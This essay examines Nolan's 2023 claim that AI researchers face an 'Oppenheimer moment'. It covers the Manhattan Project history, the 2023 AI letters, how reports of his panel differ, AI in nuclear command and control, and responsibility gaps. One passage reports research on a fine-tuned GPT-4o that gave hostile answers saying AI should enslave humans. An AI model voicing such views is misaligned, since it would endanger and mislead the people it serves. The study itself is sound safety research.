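# Christopher Nolan's 2023 remarks on AI researchers' "Oppenheimer moment"

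## The atomic bomb comparison in AI before July 2023

In July 2023 the film director Christopher Nolan said that leading AI researchers were calling this their "Oppenheimer moment". He was about to release *Oppenheimer*, a drama about J. Robert Oppenheimer, the American physicist who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. An Oppenheimer moment, in this sense, is the point at which the makers of a powerful technology confront their responsibility for what it may do. Nolan said the researchers were "looking to history" to learn what scientists owe the world when their inventions may have unintended consequences (Rolling Stone UK, *Christopher Nolan warns that AI is reaching an ‘Oppenheimer moment’*).

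People who build AI, sell it or write about it had been comparing it to the atomic bomb for months before Nolan's remarks, and in one case for years. They meant quite different things by the comparison, and most of them were not researchers.

### Oppenheimer's life and the film

Nolan adapted his screenplay for *Oppenheimer* from *American Prometheus*, a Pulitzer Prize-winning biography by Kai Bird and Martin J. Sherwin, and the film opened on 21 July 2023. J. Robert Oppenheimer had made his name as a theoretical physicist in California before he became director of Los Alamos, a secret laboratory in New Mexico. The laboratory designed the weapons for the Manhattan Project, the American effort to get an atomic bomb before Nazi Germany did. On 16 July 1945 its scientists detonated the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert, in the Trinity test. Within a month the United States had dropped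 atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

A calculation by the Los Alamos scientists caught Nolan's interest. He told Mecklin (2023), in an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that they had found a "small statistical possibility" that the Trinity explosion would set fire to the air and kill everything on the planet. Nolan said they could not completely rule this out on paper and went ahead anyway. He gave no figure for the risk, and his account is a dramatist's rather than a physicist's. The story's appeal to people who worry about AI is easy to understand, because a small group of experts accepts a risk on behalf of everyone else, who know nothing about it.

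Oppenheimer's view of his own responsibility changed sharply during 1945. Jennet Conant, who has written a history of wartime Los Alamos, recounts this in Alta Journal. In June, Oppenheimer headed a panel of scientists advising on the use of the bomb, and he argued that there was no practical alternative to using it militarily. Scientists, he wrote to the Secretary of War, had "no claim to special competence" in the political and military problems that atomic power raised. Many of his colleagues disagreed. A group at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the chemist James Franck, had proposed in the Franck Report that the United States first demonstrate the weapon and then give Japan an ultimatum. They predicted that the American monopoly would not last and that a surprise attack would set off an arms race. Oppenheimer forbade the physicist Leo Szilard to distribute a petition at Los Alamos.

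By Conant's account, Oppenheimer regretted that stand within a month of the bombings. He began pressing the Truman administration to put atomic energy under an international authority. The Franck group had already considered what such control would require, including strict inspections, since a country that gives up a weapon needs to know that its rivals have done the same. Mecklin notes that the campaign failed, at least in the short term. Oppenheimer's standing in Washington did little to help it. He told Truman that he had blood on his own hands, and Truman later called him a "cry-baby scientist".

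After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, Oppenheimer joined other eminent scientists in opposing a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon based on nuclear fusion. A report he helped draft called it a "weapon of genocide". In 1953 a former congressional aide told the FBI that Oppenheimer was a Soviet spy, and President Eisenhower cut off his access to secret information. Oppenheimer contested the decision, but after 19 days of hearings in 1954, a board of the Atomic Energy Commission refused to restore his security clearance, which ended his career in government. The commission did not find him disloyal, and Mecklin concludes from the hearing records that his opposition to the hydrogen bomb was the key to the outcome. Oppenheimer died in 1967. In December 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the order against him, saying the commission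 had broken its own rules.

Comparing an AI developer with Oppenheimer can therefore refer to at least three of his roles: the laboratory director who delivered the bomb, the adviser who thought its use was not a matter for scientists, and the campaigner whom the government excluded after he disagreed with it.

### The open letters and the strikes

The comparison caught on in the spring of 2023 because prominent people in the field had started to describe their own work as dangerous. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. The signatories said the laboratories were locked in an "out-of-control race". They wanted developers and independent experts to use the pause to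 write shared safety rules, with outside auditors to check them. More than 1,000 people signed at first, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the count soon passed 2,000.

Conant pointed out that the signatories did not explain how anyone would enforce a pause. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, opposed a pause because he thought it would "benefit China". As Conant notes, this is very close to the reasoning behind the Manhattan Project, whose founders feared a German bomb. Both sides can therefore draw on the history, with supporters of a pause citing 1945 and those who believe a rival will build the technology regardless citing 1942.

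A second, much shorter text followed in May. More than 350 technology leaders and researchers signed a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Radio Ecoshock names some of them, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who ran three of the leading AI companies, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. The signatories were ranking dangers and did not claim that AI resembles a bomb or that its makers resemble the makers of the bomb. But three chief executives had mentioned their own product alongside nuclear war, which made the comparison to Oppenheimer easy to draw.

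Many experts thought all this overblown. O'Brien (2023), in *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*, reported for the Associated Press that the field's founding scientists disagreed with one another. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and colleagues from the Quebec AI Institute gave a detailed reply, which Gardels summarises in *An ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ For The Progenitors Of AI*. They argued that species die out when another species competes with them for resources, hunts or over-consumes them, or alters the climate or their habitat, and that AI was doing none of these things. They added that AI depends on people to keep it running, so a superintelligent system would have reason to preserve them. They also thought talk of extinction distracted from existing harms, including mass surveillance, disinformation, military misuse and the loss of whole occupations.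 The argument about dependence is weaker than it looks because it holds only while the machines need human help, but the argument about distraction does not rely on it.

People in Nolan's own industry were debating the loss of jobs. The Writers Guild of America, which represents American film and television writers, had been on strike since 2 May 2023, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA went on strike on 14 July, a week before *Oppenheimer* opened. Pay was central to both disputes, but AI was also an issue. Writers wanted limits on studios' use of AI to produce or rewrite scripts. Actors wanted studios to get their consent and pay them before making digital copies of their faces and voices. Nolan was therefore promoting his film to people who already had strong feelings about AI, though mostly about work and ownership rather than the end of the world.

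### Who was comparing AI with the bomb

Staff at WIRED were already discussing the comparison when the magazine sent its editor, Maria Streshinsky, to interview Nolan for its July/August issue. In *The Apocalyptic Optimism of Christopher Nolan*, Streshinsky (2023) gives it as a reason for the interview. She writes that she was hearing people liken the present to the mid-1940s "over and over", and that many of the speakers on generative AI at the TED conference in Vancouver had brought up nuclear weapons. She raised the parallel with Nolan herself, so he had heard it from the press before he spoke about it on a stage in New York. He had also used the bomb as an analogy for reckless technology in his previous film, *Tenet*.

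The earliest well-known example comes from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who told a *New York Times* reporter in 2019 that the Manhattan Project had matched OpenAI in scale, and called it "the level of ambition we aspire to". He also paraphrased Oppenheimer: "Technology happens because it is possible." According to Fox Business' *Tech giant Sam Altman compares powerful AI research to dawn of nuclear* (2023), the newspaper published the exchange on 31 March 2023. This was a little over a week after the pause letter, and the timing changed how people read the comparison. Conant, for instance, presents it as Altman's view of GPT-4, which did not exist in 2019. In the quoted remarks, Altman was talking about size and ambition, not admitting wrongdoing. His paraphrase of Oppenheimer, if anything, implies that the individual inventor is less responsible.

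Altman later came closer to the postwar Oppenheimer. He told a Senate hearing that if AI goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong", and in June 2023 he told AI scientists in Beijing that controlling advanced systems would take the best minds from around the world, including China. Gardels likens this to Oppenheimer's call to work with adversaries on nuclear weapons. The similarity is real, but Oppenheimer was asking for control over a weapon that belonged to his government, whereas Altman was asking for cooperation while his company competed to sell the technology. In March he had defended what he called "continual deployment in the world".

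Geoffrey Hinton, the researcher in the group, best fits Nolan's description. He did much of the early work on neural networks, the technique behind systems such as ChatGPT. On 1 May 2023 the *New York Times* published an interview in which he said he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said that part of him regretted his life's work, and he consoled himself with the thought, "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have" (Fortune, 2023). For years, when people asked how he could work on something potentially dangerous, he had paraphrased Oppenheimer, saying that when you see something "technically sweet, you go ahead and do it", but he no longer gave that answer.

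Hinton, a leading scientist, was comparing his own conduct with Oppenheimer's and found that the old excuse no longer worked. He did not blame his former employer, however, saying that "Google has acted very responsibly", according to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field*. He also told the *Times* that, unlike with nuclear weapons, nobody can know whether a company or a country is working on AI in secret. This difference matters a great deal for international control, since the Franck group had counted on inspection. If Hinton is right, the remedy that Oppenheimer campaigned for, which failed for the bomb, would be even harder to apply to AI.

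Alexandr Wang drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same history. Wang founded Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training AI systems and works with the US military. He grew up in Los Alamos, where both his parents were scientists. Wang (2023), in *War, AI and the New Global Arms Race*, told his TED audience that the atomic bomb had shown that the country that brings new technology into warfare fastest "wins", and that there was no reason to expect AI to be different. He said the United States was already behind. He claimed that China was spending ten times as large a share of its military budget on AI as the United States was, and that American technology companies had made matters worse by treating government work as taboo.

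Wang never mentioned Oppenheimer in making this case. Streshinsky, who was in the audience, recalls that the last speaker, a technologist from Los Alamos, ended by saying that better AI weapons, as a deterrent, were the only way to keep world order. To her it "sounded a lot like how people thought of the atomic bomb". Oppenheimer spent his last years in government resisting that view. Wang's company stood to gain from military spending on data, though that alone doesn't make him wrong about China.

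The historian Yuval Noah Harari, author of *Sapiens*, was an outside commentator, although he had signed the pause letter. He used the bomb mainly as a contrast to AI. In an interview that The Jordan Harbinger Show released on 20 June 2023, he said that people had always decided how to use earlier inventions. Nuclear energy can light a city or destroy one, but a bomb "cannot make decisions", so a person always has to push the button. He argued that AI is the first technology that can decide for itself, and that banks and courts were already letting it influence who gets a loan or how long a prison sentence is. His reasoning about autonomous weapons was closer to the history of the Cold War. He said that every country knows killer robots are a bad idea, but they all build them because each suspects the others will. He thought that only cooperation could break the cycle, and that Russia's invasion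 of Ukraine had destroyed much of the trust needed for it.

### The phrase itself

Quartz reported in July 2023 that Harari had used the phrase "Oppenheimer moment" about AI the month before, but it did not quote him saying it. He does not use the phrase in the Harbinger interview. It appears next to his name in Gardels's essay for the magazine *Noema*, but there the words are Gardels's own, taken from Nolan. The report about Harari is probably best treated as unconfirmed. Hinton's remark about technical sweetness, the closest thing to the phrase from a researcher, does not contain it either. The public record therefore offers little support for Nolan's wording, but he was describing private conversations, so the lack of an earlier public example does not show he was wrong.

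Quartz credits the software designer Alan Cooper, who created the basis of the programming language Visual Basic, with first applying the phrase "Oppenheimer moment" to AI, in a keynote speech in February 2018. That is generous, because the conference programme's summary of the talk, *The Oppenheimer Moment* (Cooper, 2018), is about how to keep technology products in general from being "evil" and does not mention AI. Cooper defined the moment as the one "when you realize that your best intentions were subverted", because people have used your product in ways you neither expected nor wanted. His example was a programmer who is not racist but discovers that his algorithms might be.

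Cooper's definition describes software well in 2018, when social media companies were being criticized for effects they said they had never intended. It is an odd description of Oppenheimer, because nobody subverted his intentions. He set out to build a bomb for use in war, advised the government to use it, and saw it used, and his trouble was that it had worked as planned. Cooper's version fits a developer whose chatbot turns out to spread falsehoods, while the historical version fits somebody like Wang, who openly wants AI in weapons.

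## The New York panel of 15 July 2023

Nolan made his best-known remarks about AI on Saturday 15 July 2023, after a preview of *Oppenheimer* at the Whitby Hotel in New York. Universal Pictures and Nolan's production company, Syncopy, held the screening to mark the anniversary of the Trinity test, which fell the next day. Chuck Todd, then host of NBC's political interview programme *Meet the Press*, moderated a discussion between Nolan and four guests. They were Kai Bird, co-author of *American Prometheus*; Thom Mason, the current director of Los Alamos; Carlo Rovelli, a theoretical physicist who also writes popular books on physics; and Kip Thorne, a theoretical physicist and Nobel laureate who had advised Nolan on the film. Nolan told Mecklin that Thorne had attended Oppenheimer's seminars while at Princeton.

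None of the panelists was an AI researcher, so Nolan was the only person on stage reporting what AI researchers say. *Christopher Nolan wants Oppenheimer to be a cautionary tale for Silicon Valley*, written by a Verge reporter who attended, describes the audience as mostly scientists. They chuckled at the film's jokes about physicists' egos.

The event was also marketing for the film. NBCUniversal owned both the studio and NBC News. In *Christopher Nolan Tells the Story of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (2023), the company called the film a "company-wide priority" and praised the "perfect partnership" with its news division. Todd was questioning the director of his employer's biggest summer release. That may help explain why nobody asked Nolan which researchers he meant, though it is no reason to doubt what he said.

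Quartz dated the panel to 17 July and put members of the cast on it, and both details are almost certainly wrong. NBCUniversal gives the date as 15 July, as does the photo caption in CGTN's *Director Chris Nolan warns of AI reaching its 'Oppenheimer moment'* (2023). NBC News' *Exclusive Interviews with Sens. Tammy Duckworth & Dan Sullivan This Sunday* advertised excerpts from a "Saturday" conversation, and NBC News lists Nolan among the *Meet the Press* guests of 16 July. The Verge was already correcting its article about the panel at 9:55 a.m. on 17 July. None of the published line-ups includes an actor, and the actors' union, which had gone on strike the day before the panel, had rules against promoting films. Quartz may have confused the panel with a separate New York screening for the film's crew, which a Getty Images caption dates to Monday 17 July.

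### What Nolan said

Much of the discussion was about the bomb and the film. The panel briefly debated whether nuclear deterrence had worked. Nolan told a story about the Los Alamos scientists he had hired as extras, which Weiss reported for NBC in *Why Christopher Nolan Says Oppenheimer Had "Most Knowledgable Extras"*. For a scene set after Germany's surrender, he had asked them to argue about using the bomb on Japan instead, and he expected the usual background mumbling. They argued in precise technical language, some of them passionately.

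Mason credited Oppenheimer with the laboratory's "commitment to free and open debate within the walls". This is generous, since Oppenheimer had forbidden Szilard to circulate his petition there. Bird hoped the film would start a conversation about the need for scientists to advise society as public intellectuals.

Towards the end, Todd asked Nolan what he hoped Silicon Valley would learn from the film. Nolan answered, "the concept of accountability". He complained that for 15 years companies had been using the word "algorithm" without knowing what it means mathematically, and that people used it to avoid responsibility for what the algorithm did. An algorithm is a set of steps for computing something, but in the film and social media businesses the word usually refers to the software that decides what each user sees.

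Nolan called the same habit "terrifying" when applied to AI. He said AI systems would enter the military and eventually be in charge of nuclear weapons. If people could then treat the AI as separate from whoever programs and uses it, he said, "we're doomed".

Nolan seems to have brought up AI researchers himself, in reply to a question that was not about computers. In the version that Rolling Stone UK took from the trade paper Variety, Todd asked whether people would keep re-examining Oppenheimer as quantum physics and the "taming of the atom" progressed. Nolan said "I hope so" and went straight on to AI researchers and their "Oppenheimer moment".

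Todd then asked whether Silicon Valley was thinking this way. "They say that they do," Nolan replied. He chuckled, then added that this was helpful because at least it was "in the conversation". Todd had moved from researchers to Silicon Valley as a whole, and Nolan did not correct him, although a worried scientist and her employer can want quite different things. Nolan's answer was more guarded than his line about the Oppenheimer moment, because he reported that people in technology claimed to be thinking about their responsibilities but did not vouch for the claim.

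He also said that Oppenheimer's story offered no "easy answers" but could at least serve as a cautionary tale. Todd asked him a similar question about politicians, and his response is in the Dailymotion clip *Director Christopher Nolan on What Congress Should Take Away From the Film*.

### Differences between the reports

Three versions of the remarks circulated. Variety's reached most readers through other outlets, including Euronews (2023). The Verge and Syfy each had someone at the panel and published their own versions. Syfy, a television channel then owned by NBCUniversal, published its version in an article by Weiss, *AI Innovators Are in the Middle of Their Own "Oppenheimer Moment"*.

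| Point | Variety, in Euronews | The Verge | Syfy, by Weiss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who avoids responsibility for the algorithm | "People in my business" | The companies that use the word | Not reported |
| Where AI systems will go | "defensive infrastructure" | "the defense infrastructure" | "defense infrastructure" |
| Their role there | "in charge of nuclear weapons" | "charged with nuclear weapons" | Put in charge of stockpiles (a paraphrase) |
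| What would doom us | "To say that that is a separate entity" | "if we allow people to say" so | "If we allow people to say" so |
| Where researchers look for guidance | "history" | "his story" | "his story" |

The first difference, over whom Nolan was criticising, matters most. In The Verge's version he is attacking technology companies, and the reporter suggests Google, Meta and Netflix as likely targets, although Nolan named none. In Variety's version the people who "don't want to take responsibility" are in the film business. Variety's version is probably closer to what he said, since a reporter shortening a quotation could easily drop a few words about Hollywood but would have no reason to invent them. It also makes his complaint more reasonable, because studio executives, unlike Google's engineers, may not know what an algorithm is. Nolan then said that the labour disputes behind the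 strikes came from the same failure to "maintain accountability" when innovating. The Verge quotes a similar sentence without mentioning the strikes, so it reads as a comment on Silicon Valley alone.

The versions also differ about what would doom us, and this changes the meaning. Readers of Variety's version, which lacks the words "if we allow people to say", could easily conclude that Nolan expected AI to take over nuclear weapons and destroy the world. With those words, the danger is excusing the people responsible. Nolan probably did say them, because both reporters who were present heard them and "then we're doomed" needs an "if" before it.

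Both "in charge of" and "charged with" mean that somebody has given the AI a responsibility. But being in charge of a weapon suggests the power to decide on its use, while a system could be charged with something narrower, such as watching for an attack. It isn't safe to choose between the two without the recording. The remaining differences are minor. "Defensive" is probably a mishearing of "defense", and "his story" fits what Nolan said next about Oppenheimer's story, though "history" makes nearly the same point.

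### The unnamed researchers

All three versions include Nolan's central claim that leading AI researchers "literally" call the present their Oppenheimer moment. They are good evidence that he made the claim, but he is the only source for researchers having said this to him.

Nolan named nobody at the panel. In an NPR interview that Michigan Public (2023) published a month later, he attributed the phrase only to "a lot of the researchers in AI". Quartz quotes him as saying that the researchers look to Oppenheimer for guidance on how science, technology, government and society should relate to one another. This is broader than the concern he described at the Whitby, which was the duties of individual scientists. Such variation is normal for someone recalling several conversations during a press tour, but it is a reason not to rely too heavily on his exact words.

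The claim is still plausible. Hinton had been quoting Oppenheimer about his own work for years, and Streshinsky kept hearing comparisons with the 1940s before she interviewed Nolan. She was not a neutral listener, though. She disclosed in WIRED (2023) that she had helped edit a book about Oppenheimer and three women in his life, which her mother co-wrote. Even so, it would be odd if no AI researcher had ever mentioned Oppenheimer to Nolan while he was making a film about him.

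People who talk to the director of *Oppenheimer* about the dangers of their work might well choose the obvious comparison out of politeness. Even if every conversation went as Nolan described, it would tell us little about how researchers talk among themselves, or how many of them think this way. "Leading researchers" could mean three people or thirty. One of them could settle part of the question by confirming the conversation, or Nolan could by naming someone.

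### Will AI be in charge of nuclear weapons?

Nolan gave no date for his prediction about nuclear weapons, so it cannot yet be proved wrong. It also fits poorly with what he had told Mecklin in May, in an interview that did not mention AI. He said then that nuclear war was much less likely to start with bombers "getting the wrong signal" than with leaders who had come to see small nuclear weapons as acceptable. In the second scenario, human decisions would lead to war without any malfunction.

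Whether he was right depends on what the AI does. Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures and systems through which a state decides on and orders the use of nuclear weapons. Satellites and radars look for missile launches, and software helps distinguish real launches from false alarms. Officers assess the warning and brief the leader, planners supply possible responses, and the leader chooses. The order then goes to crews, who check that it is genuine before carrying it out. AI could help at nearly every step without any authority to launch. It would be fully in charge only if it could respond to a warning by launching weapons without a person deciding to.

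Governments were automating parts of this process long before modern AI. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders if an attack had killed the country's leaders. By most accounts it still depended on a few officers in a bunker. In September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Sunlight on clouds had set off the satellites' launch detectors.

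Petrov's case shows why supporting a decision is harder to separate from making it than it sounds. He overruled the computer partly because he distrusted it. A leader with perhaps ten minutes to respond may find it much harder to overrule an AI system that has been right a thousand times. The leader would still formally make the decision, but the system would have supplied the facts, the confidence in them and the list of options.

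American policy accepts AI in supporting jobs but not in the decision to use nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision on nuclear use. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said that AI would improve decision-making but must never make the decisions. If Nolan said "charged with" and meant supporting jobs, he was predicting what the American military was openly planning.

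In April 2023, three months before the panel, members of Congress led by Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill that reflected the stronger version. It would have banned federal spending on any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. Congress did not pass the bill. In the defence authorisation act for 2025, it instead adopted a statement of policy that the use of AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive action by people. This is weaker than a funding ban, and a later Congress or president could drop it more easily.

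The main international step came on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had not joined the United States in such a commitment before. The commitment is a short political statement with no means of inspection. Adding one would be difficult because an inspector would need access to some of the most secret software either country owns. The statement covers only the decision to use the weapons, so both sides remain free to use AI for warning and planning, where the Petrov problem arises.

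In December 2025 the United Nations General Assembly went further and adopted a resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command and control. It passed by a large majority, but it is not binding, and the United States and Russia voted against it. Their opposition suggests that they will resist letting countries without nuclear weapons set the rules for using AI around American and Russian ones, though it doesn't mean that either wants a machine to decide on a launch. Nobody has shown that any nuclear-armed state has given an AI system the authority to launch, so on the stronger reading Nolan's prediction has not come true.

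## What Nolan argued in his interviews, June to August 2023

Nolan had been talking to reporters about AI for weeks before the New York panel. Streshinsky's WIRED interview was online by 21 June, when Paul (2023) summarised it in *Christopher Nolan draws parallels between AI and Oppenheimer in recent interview*. Nolan then had lunch in Los Angeles with Christopher Grimes of the *Financial Times*, whose article also ran as Today in the Markets' *Director Christopher Nolan*. Grimes dates the lunch to a little over three weeks before the film opened, so around the end of June. Nolan told him that AI experts had called this their own "Oppenheimer moment", so he was using the phrase about two weeks before the panel. He didn't use it in the WIRED interview, although he said more about AI there than anywhere else. Interviews with the *Guardian*, the news agency AFP and the American broadcaster PBS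 followed in July, and one with NPR in August.

### How far the comparison goes

Nolan told Streshinsky that AI and the bomb were "not the same". He thought the bomb was still "the best analogy" for the danger of releasing a new technology without thinking, but he put it "in a class of its own" among technologies that have endangered the world. He explained why in August, telling Terry Gross on NPR's *Fresh Air* (2023) that nuclear weapons are "singular in their ability to instantly destroy life on Earth". "Instantly" is the important word, because disinformation and job losses would build up over years. Even people who fear extinction usually imagine an AI system first getting hold of weapons, laboratories or infrastructure, whereas a nuclear arsenal needs no such intermediate steps.

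AFP's *'Oppenheimer' a warning to world on AI, says director Nolan* (2023) explained "Oppenheimer moment" as a reference to the first atomic tests and the fear that one might destroy the planet. This explanation may have led readers to think Nolan was predicting a catastrophe. But he was describing a problem of how researchers should act. In the same article, he talks about researchers who look to Oppenheimer's story for guidance on "what is their responsibility".

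Nolan also distinguished the two technologies by their origins. He told Streshinsky that the physicists kept explaining to the government that splitting the atom was "a fact of nature", which they had not created, did not own, and nobody could hide. He thought you would be "very hard-pressed" to say the same about AI. If he is right, AI developers don't have an excuse that was available to the physicists.

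This is true of fission but not of the bomb, so Nolan was comparing the physics behind nuclear weapons with the engineering of AI. Chemists in Berlin split uranium in December 1938, and physicists in several countries confirmed the result within weeks. The bomb had to be built, and Nolan recalled later in the interview that something like 500,000 Americans had helped to make the first ones. AI also has a part that researchers discovered. In 2020 a team at OpenAI found that a language model's prediction errors fall along a smooth curve as its makers add data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). Nobody designed that curve, and any laboratory with enough chips can exploit it.

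The physicists argued that the bomb was coming anyway. AI developers can make the same argument without appealing to nature, and they do so by pointing to their rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI means "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice" and says the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern it. Nolan would presumably agree. But Amodei, who runs Anthropic, also calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build AI first.

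Nolan accepts very similar reasoning on Oppenheimer's behalf. In PBS News Hour's *Christopher Nolan on the challenges of 'Oppenheimer'* (2023), he describes scientists who "truly have no choice", because they could not let the Nazis get the bomb first. At least one of them, the physicist Joseph Rotblat, thought he did have a choice, and left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 after learning that Germany had no serious bomb project. If a race excuses the Los Alamos scientists, Nolan needs to explain why it doesn't excuse OpenAI. He could have said that no AI company faces a rival as bad as Nazi Germany, or that AI companies have more time to decide, but he said neither.

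### The abdication of responsibility

"I identify the danger as the abdication of responsibility," Nolan told Streshinsky. He was making the same complaint about AI that he would later make about algorithms at the New York panel. He argued that people who believe AI is all-powerful will also believe that whoever used it did not really decide anything, so nobody will answer for the harm, whether military or economic. He compared this to the worship of false idols, in which people make something in their own image and claim godlike powers because they made it.

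Nolan proposed treating AI as a tool, so that the person who uses it stays responsible. He warned against giving AI the legal status of a human being, as the law had done with corporations.

Nolan was impatient with some of the apocalyptic talk about AI. He cited a *Los Angeles Times* article that presented OpenAI's warnings as a sales pitch, because everybody wants a product that its maker calls too dangerous to release. He added that he did think the danger was real. He also complained that AI in weapons had been an apparent problem for years, but few journalists had bothered to write about it until a chatbot could write for a local newspaper.

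He was just as suspicious of employers in film. He was a member of the striking Writers Guild, but his contract as director and producer obliged him to promote *Oppenheimer*. He told Gross that companies had "taken advantage of technological shifts" which the guilds' contracts did not yet reflect. He told the *Financial Times* more bluntly that studios and technology companies had used streaming as a "loophole" to avoid paying residuals, the fees that writers and actors earn when a company reuses their work. The loophole had nothing to do with AI, but it is a good example of what worried him, because the companies had changed how they delivered work and then behaved as if an old obligation no longer applied.

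Nolan was optimistic about AI in visual effects, however. He called the machine learning behind deepfakes "an extraordinary step forward". He expected software trained on huge amounts of data about how things look, and how light reacts to materials, to help build environments on screen, down to a doorway or a window. He said an artist who draws an astronaut works from memory or a few references, whereas AI uses "the entire history of imagery". He saw that this raised serious questions about artists' rights. He had modest ambitions for using the technology himself, describing himself as an "old analog fusty filmmaker" who might paint out the safety wires after a stunt. By the summer of 2026, shortly before the release of his next film, *The Odyssey*, he was less optimistic. TechSpot reported that he saw limited room for generative AI to grow in film because practical effects were coming back.

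### Systems that do what nobody intended

Unlike a hammer, which does only what its user makes it do, an AI system that learns from data can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its user foresaw. When it does, it is not obvious that "the person who wields it" has done anything wrong.

Matthias turned this into a philosophical problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). We normally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does. He argued that they cannot, even in principle, predict what a learning machine will do, so it would be wrong to hold them morally responsible or legally liable for it. Society can either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody will answer for some of the harms. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, defines the problem more generally as a mismatch between how much responsibility leading theories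 let us assign and how much people strongly feel somebody should bear. He notes that philosophers claim to find such gaps in governments and corporations too.

Experiments have since made Matthias's premise easier to believe. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of answers containing computer code with undisclosed security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, about a fifth of the model's answers were then hostile or harmful, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the training examples so that the user asked for insecure code to teach a security class. A company that accidentally trained a model on insecure code could have ended up with a hostile chatbot.

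This is a serious problem for the word "tool" but a smaller one for Nolan's conclusion. Betley's team could not have predicted those particular answers. But since they published, any developer who follows the research has known that narrow training can have broad effects, and can test for them. More generally, a company that releases a system it knows it cannot predict can be held responsible for that decision, just as we blame a man who lets a tiger out even though a tiger isn't a tool. Some philosophers think there is no responsibility gap, and that too many people are responsible, so each can blame the others. If they are right, Nolan chose his word well, since only someone who has a responsibility can abdicate it.

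Courts can assign liability for an AI system's actions without first settling the philosophical questions about responsibility. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ruled on a case that raised the kind of accountability problem Nolan had described in his interviews. A chatbot on Air Canada's website had wrongly told a bereaved customer that he could claim a discounted fare after travelling. According to the tribunal, the airline was suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay the customer about 800 Canadian dollars.

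The European Union has gone further with its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into law by 9 December 2026. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology makes a defect too hard to prove, a court may presume one. Matthias's inference from "could not predict" to "cannot be liable" fails as a matter of law, because legislators can base liability on selling the product instead of on foreseeing the harm.

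Responsibility involves more than compensation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) split the problem into gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. Roughly, these concern who deserves blame, who can explain their conduct to the people it affects, whether public bodies can justify their decisions to citizens, and whether the people who build and use a system feel obliged to prevent harm. Strict liability compensates the victim and gives companies a reason to be careful, but it doesn't make a general explain why he trusted a targeting system. Nolan was mostly worried about active responsibility and public accountability, the gaps that liability law does least to close. Matthias has since moved closer to Nolan's position. The Irish Times (2023) reports his view that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

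### Can anyone regulate it?

Streshinsky mentioned that people were calling for an international agency to govern AI. Nolan called this "the oldest political trick in the book of the tech companies". He named Mark Zuckerberg, who had been asking for regulation for years, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whom a jury convicted of fraud that November. Nolan thought companies could safely ask for regulation because elected officials "can't possibly understand these issues". He found it "very disingenuous" for today's inventors to say they need regulation.

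Over lunch with the *Financial Times*, Nolan said of AI, "Clearly this is something that needs to be regulated." He said a single country struggles to control technology companies because they cross borders, often aggressively. He compared this to Oppenheimer's campaign for international control, which met resistance from governments that feared losing sovereignty.

These views are more consistent than they first appear. Someone can want AI regulated and still distrust the people asking for regulation. The difficulty of regulating AI is a reason for that distrust, since a company risks little by requesting a law it expects nobody to write. But Nolan doesn't identify anyone who could write the law. He thinks politicians lack the knowledge and companies aren't being honest. Oppenheimer wanted scientists to work out the rules from inside the establishment, and Nolan believes Oppenheimer's downfall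 showed that governments would never allow it. Nolan did start to tell Streshinsky what was "incumbent on the creators", but he broke off to talk about Oppenheimer and never finished the sentence.

Nolan had some grounds for cynicism in 2023. In May, Altman asked the Senate for an agency to license powerful AI models. In June, *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken parts of its AI law.

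Nolan's most specific claim was that AI development would be harder to detect than a bomb programme. He told Streshinsky that Britain had excellent scientists and an advanced bomb programme, but gave its work to the Americans because it lacked the resources. Making a bomb was "a massive physical process", he said, which is why other countries can still detect it. "And I don't think any of this applies to AI," he said. He made the same argument to the *Guardian*, citing the $2 billion cost of the first bombs.

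He was largely wrong about this, at least for the most powerful models. Training one now takes an industrial site. OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, was planned at about 1.2 gigawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Since late 2025, the research group Epoch AI has tracked the biggest sites with satellite images and building permits, and it estimates their power use partly from the cooling equipment. The chips are also a bottleneck, because very few companies can make the most advanced ones.

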